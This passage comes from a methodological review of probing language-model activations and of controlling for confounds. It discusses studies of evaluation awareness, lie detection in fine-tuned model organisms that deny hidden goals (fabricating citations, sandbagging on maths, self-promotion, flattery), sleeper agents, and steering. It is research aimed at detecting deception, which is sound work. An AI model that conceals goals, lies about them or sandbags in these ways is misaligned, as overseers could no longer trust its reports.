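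Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four groups, 5,733 prompts in all, to test whether models could sort the prompts in their answers. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts. Nayan and colleagues accept the paired probe as a genuine signal of context, and they believe more generally that models represent more about evaluation than their answers reveal. That may be right, but a probe that detects where a prompt came from would produce the same gap between probe and answer.

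They also report that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of another set of test-like and deployment-like questions, while the models' own accuracy fell sharply. The rewrites preserved meaning, so they also preserved any difference in subject matter between the two classes.

Holding out whole sources would be a better test of the repair. A researcher could train the probe on ShareGPT and some of the benchmarks, then test it on a different benchmark and a different chat log, each in both formats. She could also present every ShareGPT message twice, once as a user's question and once as an examiner's. The source would then be the same in both conditions, but the problem of the words that indicate the context would return.

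If crossing features in the training data is impractical, researchers can cross them in the test set alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. The probe's score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.0% to 60.5%. The score of the best of three text-only classifiers, one of them a bag-of-words model, fell from 86.0% to 38.6%. Much of the probe's original score therefore depended on the cues, but its lead over the best text-only classifier grew from 8 points to almost 22.

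Crossing can also separate a computed value from its ingredients. Suppose a probe finds the sum $a + b$ in a model's activations. It might be reading traces of $a$ and $b$ and combining them itself. Merin varied both numbers independently and wrote each problem twice, once with a plus and once with a minus. After removing whatever the separate digits could predict, Merin measured the share of the remaining variation in the activations that the sum and the difference each explained. Let $D_+$ be the sum's lead on plus problems and $D_-$ the difference's lead on minus problems. The test statistic is

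$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}.$$

If the sum explains 6% and the difference 2% whatever the operation, then $D_+ = 0.04$, $D_- = -0.04$ and $I = 0$. The activations reflect the sum more than the difference, but this doesn't change with the calculation required. If instead the difference explains 5% and the sum 3% on the minus problems, then $D_- = 0.02$ and $I = 0.03$.

An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies, and it failed on a value the model was about to write. Probes could read random functions of the two numbers with accuracies of 0.99 to 1.00, so the correct function could not score noticeably higher. The version based on shares passed new checks of this kind in two models and gave no false positives in 420 simulated datasets that contained only mixtures of the inputs. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, the test detected an unwritten intermediate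 result that followed the operation, though the effect was narrow and accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation. However, in small models that Merin trained from scratch, the test was positive wherever the value was present, whether or not the model later used it.

### Discarding examples until the conditions match

Often the data already exist, and the researcher can only choose which examples to keep. Suppose condition A has 60 short prompts and 40 long ones, while condition B has 20 short and 80 long. A classifier that labels every short prompt A and every long prompt B is right on 140 of the 200, or 70%. If the researcher keeps 20 short and 40 long prompts from each condition, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

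She has also discarded 80 examples, and a probe trained on less data usually performs worse. A lower score after matching could mean that the probe had been relying on length, or only that it had less data to learn from. She can separate these effects by training another probe on 60 randomly chosen prompts from each condition. If accuracy is 0.90 on the full data, 0.84 on the random subset and 0.83 on the matched subset, length accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.07 drop.

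*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) used this control to test whether a model's activations encode when it learned something. The study replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about one group of aliases after another. Linear probes could then distinguish aliases in the earliest group from those in the latest with over 90% accuracy, on aliases not used to train the probes. The spelling of a random alias gives no clue to when it appeared in training, and probes on a model without the fine-tuning scored 50%. But recent training might also make the model's activations larger or its predictions more confident, and a probe could detect either.

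For a version with two training stages, the researchers computed six statistics of each activation, including its length and its largest entry. They divided the range of each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late examples in every combination of bins. An activation that is both unusually long and unusually spiky is therefore equally common in the two groups. At eight of the last ten token positions, the balanced probes did about as well as probes trained on a random subset of the same size. Balancing seven measures of the model's confidence, such as the entropy of its next-token prediction, made a larger difference, but only at the other two positions. Balancing measures computed from 20 sampled continuations lowered the probes' performance by several percentage points at most positions, but most of the signal remained.

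Dividing each of six statistics into 15 bins gives $15^6$, or about 11.4 million, combinations, but the probes had only 12,800 training examples. Coarse bins retain more data but leave differences within each bin, while fine bins may contain examples from only one condition. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes for categories of word, compares each category with random tokens matched on frequency, length and several other properties, and relaxes the match when a bin is empty. This is a reasonable compromise, but it reintroduces the confound where the two groups differ most, so a study that does this should report how often it relaxed the match.

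### Subtracting the confound afterwards

The last method, residualisation, keeps every example. The researcher fits a regression that predicts each activation from the suspect features, subtracts the prediction, and trains the probe on the residual. This needs no new data, but it removes only the effects that the regression can express, and it works only if the features and the label vary separately.

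Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, challenged the idea that models have distinct internal states for different kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they regressed out each problem's source dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes. They concluded that the probe had separated the problems entirely by format.

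A toy example shows why that fall was inevitable. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first recording the kind of reasoning and the second recording the page layout. The two classes are deductive problems, which all come from one dataset, and abductive problems, which all come from another.

| Problem | Activation | Average for its dataset | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive 1 | (4, 1) | (5, 2) | (−1, −1) |
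| Deductive 2 | (6, 3) | (5, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Abductive 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| Abductive 2 | (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) |

Regressing out the dataset means subtracting each dataset's average. The two classes then have identical residuals, so no probe can tell them apart. This removes both the layout signal and the reasoning signal, which was real by assumption.

The same thing happens to a linear probe on realistic data, where the residuals are not identical but their averages are. Take $n$ examples per class, with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1. When all the weights are zero, the probe gives every example a probability of ½, and the gradient of the logistic-regression loss with respect to the weights is

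$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - y_i\right) h_i = \frac{n}{2}\left(\bar{h}_0 - \bar{h}_1\right).$$

If the class averages are equal, the gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero gradient is the best fit, so the trained probe does no better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated effects a little, so it removes the averages almost completely.

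The study labeled each problem's kind of reasoning by its source dataset, so a problem from LogiQA counted as deductive. A probe for the dataset also scored 100%. This shows that the design cannot be used to tell whether a probe detects format or reasoning. The many comparisons that take each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark have the same defect. The result does not show that the reasoning modes are absent.

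Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may have removed genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. They held the number of options constant by comparing LogiQA with ARC, which both have four, and the probe remained nearly perfect. The number of options therefore can't fully explain the probe's performance, but the two datasets still differ in vocabulary, subject and reasoning. The researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each mode, and the closest description matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time. That suggests the model reasons in much the same way across modes, but the measure depends on three handwritten descriptions.

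Residualisation leaves less to work with when the confound is strongly correlated with the label. If their correlation is $r$, the fraction of the label's variance that remains after a regression on the confound is $1 - r^2$. For example, if two balanced classes match two sources in 90% of cases, $r$ is 0.8 and 36% of the variance remains, while if they always match, none remains. Whenever the label and confound are correlated, a regression on the confound alone also attributes their shared contribution to the confound, so the residuals understate any real signal. A researcher can check for this before running a model by tabulating the label against each feature she plans to remove, and she needs different prompts if any cell is empty.

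### When matching removes the state

All four methods assume that the matched feature does not cause the state being probed, but sometimes it does. For example, a model needs cues to detect that it is being tested, and four lettered options are a strong cue. If a researcher removes every such cue from the test prompts, the dataset may be well matched but contain no prompts in which the model detects a test.

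This objection allows another reading of Devbunova's results. The standard probe's 94.5% counts as error because the messages originally came from users, but the model receives only a multiple-choice question and may well classify it as a test. Nayan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers followed the same pattern, with a score above 0.9 on benchmark-format evaluation prompts and near zero on benchmark-format deployment prompts. The standard probe may therefore have matched the model's own classification, in which case paired training taught the second probe to contradict it. Alternatively, the probe and the answers may both have responded to layout, with no further state behind either. The four groups can't distinguish these explanations, because they are labelled by where each prompt came from, not by how the model classified it.

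Two studies from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, raise the same question by removing text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. If such a filter only withholds the tokens' activations from the probe, the model has still read the instruction to underperform, and the internal state should remain. Deleting the text before the model runs, however, may remove that state too.

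The researchers also trained model organisms (models deliberately given a known property) that showed the behaviour without ever putting it into words. Probes scored 0.58 on the bias organism, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 on the sandbagging organism, compared with 0.89. Over-matching is a less likely explanation for these results, because the models still showed the behaviour and just didn't mention it. But a model trained to underperform may not be in the same state as one following an instruction to underperform, so a probe for the second state could fail on the first model.

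*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were deleted. The probes clearly depended on those words, but deleting them did more than remove a cue, because a score so far below chance means the probes still separated the two classes, with the order reversed. The edited prompts must therefore have differed in some other systematic way.

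Matching on a consequence of the state causes a similar problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that their signal for training order might reflect some notion of confidence. If so, balancing the data on confidence would remove part of the signal they were looking for. Their probes mostly still worked after the balancing, which makes the result stronger because the balancing may have made the test too hard. If the probes had failed, it would have been unclear whether the balancing had removed a confound or the state itself.

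A probe's failure on matched prompts is informative only if the researcher checks that the state was still present. The researcher can ask the model, in a separate run, whether each matched prompt is a test. If its answers don't differ between the conditions, a chance-level probe score is weak evidence against the probe. The probe needs a check as well. In Sion's first round with role-swapped mazes, the probe identified the easy control location only 39.9% of the time. Sion had required 80% in advance, so Sion classed the chance-level result for the rejected path as inconclusive and collected more data.

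A researcher can also produce the same state through unrelated cues. In one set of prompts, only the layout suggests a test, for example through lettered options. In another, the layout is casual, but the sender mentions that the answers will be scored. If a probe trained on the first set works on the second, it can't be relying on lettered options or on the word "scored".

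## Changing the internal state while the text stays the same

Even a well-made minimal pair differs in one word, and a probe may be detecting that word. Researchers can remove this difference by giving the model the same tokens in both conditions and either changing its weights or adding a vector during the run. Any difference between the activations must then come from that change.

When the text is the same in both conditions, a classifier that sees only the text receives each input with both labels, so its AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the classifier's size. Identical text is the strongest control for content because it rules out every surface feature, including those nobody has thought to check. It doesn't rule out side effects of the intervention. Fine-tuning changes many activations that have nothing to do with belief, and an added vector changes the activations whether or not the model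 uses it.

### The same denial from two models

Researchers can change the weights by training a model organism to have a hidden goal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal. The model admits the goal only when the user gives a password, which is some evidence that it knows about the goal. An ordinary model would truthfully give the same denial, so the denial alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. In Anthropic's 2024 experiments with sleeper agents, by contrast, the trigger appeared in the prompt, so the text differed between conditions.

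Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on eight model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have hidden goals. Each is Qwen3.6-27B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. One organism assumes that the user is a woman and tailors its advice to that assumption, and another fabricates citations when answering questions about AI safety. All eight deny their goals when asked.

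The researchers trained the probes on FIBS rather than on these denials. FIBS is a large set of transcripts in which the context or common knowledge shows whether the assistant's last message is false. They ran each organism on these transcripts and trained a separate probe on its activations, so features that distinguish one organism from another could not lower a probe's training error.

To score a denial, the researchers deleted the model's written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then prefilled the answer, once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and the probe read the tokens of this last exchange. If $s$ is the probe's score, with higher values for falsehoods, the contrast score of a transcript $x$ is

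$$c(x) = s(x, \text{Yes}) - s(x, \text{No}).$$

After a lie, "Yes." is a second lie and "No." is true; after an honest denial, the reverse holds. Suppose the probe gives 2 points to a false answer and −2 to a true one, but adds 5 points to both answers in one transcript because of its topic. If that transcript contains an honest denial, its "Yes." scores 3, while the "Yes." after a lie in another transcript scores 2, so the honest denial wrongly ranks above the lie. Subtracting the "No." score from the "Yes." score corrects the order, giving $3 - 7 = -4$ for the honest denial and $2 - (-2) = 4$ for the lie. The subtraction removes a bias only if the bias affects both answers equally.

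In the main example of *Telling FIBS*, two model organisms deny having the same goal, but the denial is a lie for one and true for the other. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials. Each model wrote its own denials, so the texts matched closely but perhaps not word for word. Giving both models the same prewritten denial would remove that difference.

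### Letting each model play both roles

In that comparison, one organism supplied all the lies and another supplied all the honest denials. Fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, and here those traces predict the label perfectly. If the researchers scored each organism with its own probe, as they did in their main test, a difference between the two probes' scales could also separate the lies from the honest denials.

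A crossed design deals with both problems by having each organism deny its own goal and the goals of the others:

| | Denies goal A | Denies goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Organism A | Lie | Honest |
| Organism B | Honest | Lie |

The weights and the probe are constant within each row, so a probe that only distinguishes the organisms has an AUROC of 0.5 there. The topic is constant within each column. A probe that scores denials of goal A above denials of goal B, whichever organism makes them, has an AUROC of 1 in the first row and 0 in the second. To do well in both rows, a probe must use information about which organism is denying which goal.

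Hollinsworth and colleagues used this design for their main test. A judge model labelled the answers, and a second check kept only lies where the model's reasoning stated the goal and honest denials where it did not. The table compares the probe with the self-report logit, which is the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" after the question about truthfulness. This logit measures how much more likely the model is to admit a lie than to deny it.

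| Hidden behaviour | Lies / honest denials | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes animal welfare | 153 / 505 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 306 / 287 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Fabricates citations | 108 / 495 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 261 / 209 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 282 / 277 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 621 / 475 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
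| Assumes the user is a man | 456 / 541 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company | 255 / 434 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A probe that ranked denials only by topic would average about 0.5 across the eight organisms, so topic can't explain these scores. The probe's flexibility can't explain them either, because simple linear probes reached a median of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the most complex design. The internal difference is therefore real, but the self-report logit also had a median of 0.91, so in this test the probe revealed little that the model's output probabilities didn't already show.

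The crossed design leaves one confound in place. Each organism's fine-tuning included false denials of its own goal, so a probe might detect that a denial was trained rather than that it is false. The Bird Labs organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained, can be used to check for this. It recommends the company only when one line of the system prompt labels the user as an enterprise customer. On held-out questions about computer hardware, it did so in 158 of 159 cases for enterprise customers and in none of 159 for free users. The same denial from the same weights is therefore false when the user is an enterprise customer and true when the user is a free user.

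With enterprise customers, the organism's denials of its own goal scored higher than its honest denials of other goals, with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, the AUROC was 0.745, and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs, compared with 94% before. The training data covered both kinds of user, so the organism had presumably been trained to make these denials to both. That training or the topic may account for the 0.745, which is a more realistic baseline here than 0.5, but neither readily explains the increase to 0.997. The text is no longer identical in this check, since one word in the system prompt differs between the two groups of users, but that word is constant within each group.

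The probe did worst on the organism that underperforms on maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't believe it has the goal when the conversation contains no maths. Their evidence is that the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they put a maths question and the model's answer before the denial. They also tested an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it too did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80.

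Their explanation may be right, but if every probe failure is taken as a sign that the state was absent, no result can count against the probe. The maths example also puts the behaviour into the visible conversation, so part of the improvement may come from the text, which the design was supposed to hold constant.

### An earlier failure on the same organisms

Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute that had reached a much less favourable conclusion. It tested 13 organisms of seven types, built on two related Qwen models, with three detectors that read activations or output probabilities:

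- The Apollo probe, a design from 2025 by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, averages a probe's scores over the model's visible answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.

All three had worked well on models that a prompt instructed or pressured to lie, but they did much worse on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5.

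| Median score | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe tended to score lies higher than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 because the cut-off was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the cut-off so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses, and that value didn't carry over to the organisms.

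A model that makes false statements isn't necessarily lying. Fine-tuning may teach it to believe what it says, or to produce a denial by reflex without any underlying belief. In either case, a lie detector should not detect a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

For their own organisms, they kept only answers whose written reasoning showed the belief. They had also trained the organisms on such reasoning, so they added tasks from outside the training data where the belief would matter without anyone asking about it. In one task, the user asks for "I went to the bakery" in French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The organisms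 that underperform on maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of held-out maths questions. This is compatible with Hollinsworth and colleagues' explanation for their weak result, because a belief that shapes the answer to a maths question may be inactive when a user only asks about the belief.

This kind of verification is partly circular. To prove that an organism holds a belief, researchers must already be able to detect it, so they can only test probes on beliefs they can already detect. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it favours any detector that reads the written reasoning, including their own, which scored 0.82.

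The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning itself had caused the failure by giving the original model a system prompt that described the gender behaviour, instead of training the behaviour in. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted versions, so fine-tuning may explain its drop on the trained versions. The other two detectors were near chance even on the prompted versions, which suggests that they don't generalise to this kind of lie, whether it is prompted or trained.

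The two groups' results are closer than they seem. In a direct comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94 for their best probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. But their probe read transcripts that included the reasoning, and they had selected lies whose reasoning stated the goal, so the text already contained the answer. Only the scores without the reasoning test for an internal state. The groups also used different training data, different honest answers for comparison and different probes. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached median AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.86 in the direct comparison, depending on the layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the more complex probe and haven't separated the remaining causes. On the maths organism, their best probe scored 0.70, slightly below the Did-You-Lie probe's score of about 0.74.

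### Adding a state during the run

Steering avoids the traces of fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* uses it to test whether models report a state that an experimenter has put into them. The study uses a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg computed from descriptions of pain and matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other controls. It adds this vector, or one for sadness or fear, at every token of a neutral task and of the model's answer. A sham run repeats the steps without a vector. In a new turn, the model reports whether anything has changed, choosing among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

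The dose is the length of the added vector relative to the average length $\bar{h}$ of an activation at that layer:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert c\,v \rVert}{\bar{h}},$$

where $v$ is the direction and $c$ its strength. The doses ran from 0.3 to 1.5. At 0.6, roughly the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the vector is 60% as long as a typical activation.

Steering also changes the words of the answer, so the study ran every steered transcript a second time with the same words but no vector, to measure how accurate a probe could be from the text alone. The linear probe used the last token before the report to distinguish pain from sadness in tasks that were not in its training data. Across three models, its balanced accuracy was between 98% and 100% with the vector applied to the task and answer, and between 58% and 77% without the vector.

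The models' own reports showed almost no sign of the changed internal state. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. In the two smaller models, the steering vector added less than 2.5 percentage points beyond the effect of the altered text alone in 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and dose.

### Why a null result needs a known positive

A score of zero may occur simply because the vector's effect fades before the report, the answer format prevents the model from expressing it, or the scoring program contains a bug. A known positive, a case where the experimenter has made sure there is something to find, tests whether the procedure can find it.

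The study trained a small adapter on 80 tasks to report the condition from transcripts that all contained the same unsteered answer, then tested it on 40 other tasks. With the adapter, the two smaller models named the correct condition every time, as did Qwen2.5-32B under the wording used in training. Without it, the same models named pain, sadness or fear in 0% of trials on the same transcripts.

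This shows that the information reaches the point where the model writes its report and that the report format can express it, so the failure to report it comes from the untrained model. But the adapter recognised almost none of the directions it wasn't trained on (0% in Llama and 0% to 6% in Qwen2.5-7B). It had learned to name particular vectors, so its success doesn't show that the models have a general ability to introspect which they fail to use.

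Before concluding from a chance-level score that a state is absent, a researcher can inject a state of known strength into the same prompts and check that her probing procedure detects it. A procedure that detects an injected vector 1.5 times as long as the activation may still miss a natural state a tenth of that size. Repeating the test with weaker and weaker injections shows the weakest state the procedure can detect.

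### What decoding an injected vector leaves open

With identical text, the average difference between steered and sham activations at the layer and tokens of the injection is

$$(\bar{h} + c\,v) - \bar{h} = c\,v,$$

where $\bar{h}$ now stands for the average unsteered activation. The difference-in-means direction is simply the vector that the experimenter added. A random vector of the same length would be just as easy to find there, although it stands for nothing.

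The injected-pain result shows a little more, because the probe read a token to which no vector had been added. The model's attention had carried the effect there from earlier tokens. But the experimenter still chose the vector that started the effect, and none of this shows that the model enters such a state by itself.

The study then changed the text again, to look for the state where it might arise naturally. It addressed 20 insults and threats to the assistant, a coworker or the user, and measured how far each moved the activations along the pain direction. At the late layer used for the main probe, insults to the assistant moved them 4 to 10 standard deviations further than neutral requests did, but the same insults to a coworker moved them even further. In Qwen2.5-32B, insults to the assistant had the largest effect in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early and middle ones. Ordinary text can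 therefore move activations along the pain direction, but the effect is often at least as strong when someone else is the target, so it is weak evidence that the model has such a state of its own.

### Steering against random directions

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe decodes by steering the model along the probe's direction and observing its behaviour. They need to compare the result with steering in other directions, because a large enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and some disrupted answers will happen to fit the prediction.

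In the injected-pain study, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials when injected with the pain vector and in 16% to 29% when injected with a sadness vector of the same length. Disruption alone could explain this gap only if the pain vector were more disruptive than the sadness vector.

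Sahoo and colleagues, whose probes separated three reasoning benchmarks perfectly, ran the more common comparison with random directions. They steered Qwen3-14B along the vector from one benchmark's average activation to another's, then repeated the runs with 20 random vectors of equal length. Their measure of recovered accuracy was 40.0% for the targeted vector and 31.7% for the random ones. To judge the difference, they counted the $k$ random directions out of $N$ that did at least as well as the targeted one:

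$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

Sahoo and colleagues' $p$ of 0.286 corresponds to $6/21$, so five of the 20 random directions matched or beat the targeted one. They conclude that the direction has no functional link to the kind of reasoning, but a test this small can't establish that. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible $p$ is $1/21$, or 0.048, so $p$ could fall below 0.05 only if the targeted direction beat all 20. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 random directions. Sahoo and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses this direction. Even a clear effect would have been ambiguous, because the vector also carries the difference in format between the benchmarks.

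Random vectors of equal length may not be a fair match either, because models are more sensitive to some directions than others. The injected-pain study instead rescaled its random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain vector did, to within 3%. If the targeted direction still affects the predicted behaviour more than these matched random vectors do, general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

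### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

Researchers also test use by removing a direction, which they call ablation. For a probe direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, they replace each activation with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

and let the model continue. They usually take a large fall in task accuracy as evidence that the model needed the information, and no fall as evidence that it didn't.

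*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because ablating one direction usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a model stores a label $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Ablation gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on $h'$ reads $y$ perfectly from the second entry. If the rest of the model uses the first entry, its performance collapses even though $h'$ still contains $y$. If it uses the second, its performance stays the same even though it depends completely on $y$.

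Training a new probe on the ablated activations tests whether the ablation removed the information. Jiang did this in small models trained to track the depth of nested brackets or the parity of a bit string (whether it has an odd or even number of ones). In one transformer, probes trained before and after the ablation both scored 1.000. After one direction was removed, new probes were within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the ablation still reduced the models' task accuracy by almost a third, which most researchers would have taken as proof that the models needed the information.

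A better test removes the information more thoroughly. Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe beats chance. This can remove dozens of directions, which damages the model regardless of what they contain, so Jiang compared the result with deleting random subspaces of the same dimension. In two pretrained models, erasing the information reduced relative task accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 0.03. One of them, a Mamba model, had lost only 0.02% on the parity task when Jiang ablated a single direction, so the simpler test would have led to the opposite conclusion.

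In every pretrained model that Jiang examined, the layer where a probe scored highest was also several blocks later than the layer where ablation did the most damage. A researcher who intervenes only at the probe's best layer may therefore miss where the model uses the information. Jiang's models had at most 410 million parameters. The method also erases only what a linear probe can read, so a model whose behaviour doesn't change after the erasure may still be using the same information in a nonlinear form.

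## What score to expect if the state is absent

A probe's AUROC should be compared with the score the same procedure would get on a model without the state. That score can be above 0.5, the chance level, so an AUROC of 0.69 may be weaker evidence of the state than it looks. Researchers estimate the score with baselines, each of which repeats the experiment without one ingredient, such as the true labels, the activations or the model's training. If removing an ingredient barely changes the score, the original score didn't depend on it.

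### Control tasks and what the probe can learn by itself

A flexible probe may learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this capacity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives a word's activation and picks one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence.

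The control task keeps the activations, the set of tags and roughly the frequency of each tag. It destroys the relation between tags and grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang called the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with linear probes and with multilayer ones:

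| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one could have learned nearly any assignment of tags to words. It could have solved the real task largely by memorising, because many English words nearly always have the same tag, but this doesn't prove that it did. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better with arbitrary labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

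Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer worked, and so did penalising large weights or training on fewer examples, but only at some settings. Ranking ELMo's first two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

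The method depends on the same words appearing in the training and test data. If a fraction $q$ of the test words also occur in training, and guessing is right with probability $c$, the best possible accuracy on the control task is

$$q + (1 - q)\,c.$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $c = 0.10$, that is 0.955. With $q = 0$, it is just $c$.

Most probes for internal states read one activation per prompt, and no prompt occurs twice. If each prompt gets a random label, nothing the probe memorises in training helps on the test set. Even a very flexible probe then scores at chance, and the control task is the same as shuffling the labels. To measure memorisation, the researcher has to attach the random labels to something that recurs, as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with positions in a chain of thought. If she has 100 tasks in ten versions each, she can draw one random label per task, train on five versions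 of each task and test on the other five. A high score would show that the probe can memorise tasks, so she would have to hold out whole tasks in the real experiment.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) object that control tasks don't isolate the probe's contribution. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method puts trained vectors before the text so that GPT-2 itself produces the right tag as its next token. They then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

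| Accuracy (%) | Trained GPT-2, real task | Trained GPT-2, control task | Random GPT-2, real task | Random GPT-2, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on the control task depends on GPT-2's weights as well as on the probe. The multilayer probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% when random weights replaced the trained ones. The two baselines also lead to different conclusions about prompting, which is the least selective method on the trained model but learns the least from the random one.

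Accuracy on a control task reflects both the probe's capacity and how clearly the activations identify each word. Hewitt and Liang rely on this in their own comparison of layers. Selectivity is therefore a good way to choose between probes on the same activations but a poor way to compare models, because one model may encode word identity more clearly than another.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels leaves the activations, the class sizes and every step of the analysis unchanged, but it removes any link between the activations and the labels, including links that run through a confound. A shuffle can therefore test whether a probe's score could be due to chance, such as overfitting or a lucky choice of layer, but it can't test for confounding.

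Suppose a dataset has 50 true statements and 50 false ones, and the word "not" appears in every false statement and no true one. A probe that detects only "not" has an AUROC of 1. Shuffling the labels makes "not" about equally common in both classes, so the AUROC falls to about 0.5. The AUROC of a probe that detected the model's beliefs would fall in the same way.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël reports that a classifier given only word counts, and no activations, separated test-like prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The same procedure averaged 0.515 over 20 shuffles of the labels, with a standard deviation of 0.046. The classifier easily passes the shuffle test, although it can't have detected anything inside a model.

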